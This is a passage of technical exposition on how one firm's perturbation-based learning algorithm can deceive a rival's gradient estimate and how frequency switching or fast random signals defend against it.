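A victim who can see the rival's action could check it for the victim's own frequency. A victim who sees only its own payoff could switch to a new frequency without warning. When firm 1 deceives firm 2 at δ = 0.9, firm 2 measures a slope of zero, but its true slope is −75. If firm 2 switched frequencies, it would measure the true slope until firm 1 found the new frequency.

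This test can't prove that the rival is deceptive. A follower that honestly adjusts its action within each cycle of the leader's perturbation also moves in step with the perturbation, and the leader would measure a similar change.

Switching frequencies often would reduce the deceiver's influence, because its frequency would not match its victim's part of the time. But the players still need distinct frequencies, and those who switch without coordinating will sometimes choose frequencies that are too close together.

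Random signals have no frequency to discover, but how much they help depends on whether the rival can see them before acting. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) formalizes this for players who choose in rounds. The bias depends on the covariance between the victim's perturbation and the signal that the deceiver intercepts. If the covariance is zero, the intercepted signal can't shift the equilibrium in this way. A victim who draws a fresh random perturbation each round is therefore safe from a rival who has to act before learning anything about the draw, but randomness gives no protection if the draw leaks out first.

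In continuous time, the deceiver has to copy the victim's signal before it changes. In the 2025 simulation with random signals, the signal's correlation with its earlier value fell to 37% after 0.0005 time units and to 2% after 0.002. A copy with those delays would keep only 37% and 2% of its effect, respectively.

A rival that sees its own payoff without delay wouldn't even need to identify the random signal. Near its best response, its payoff fluctuates mainly because of the victim's perturbation, so the rival could add a multiple of those fluctuations to its action. Noise in its measurements would make its action more erratic but wouldn't reduce the average bias, because the noise is uncorrelated with the victim's signal.

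The best defence would thus be a random signal that changes faster than any rival can react. Players whose payoffs take time to settle can't use one, because they have to perturb slowly enough for the payoff to respond.
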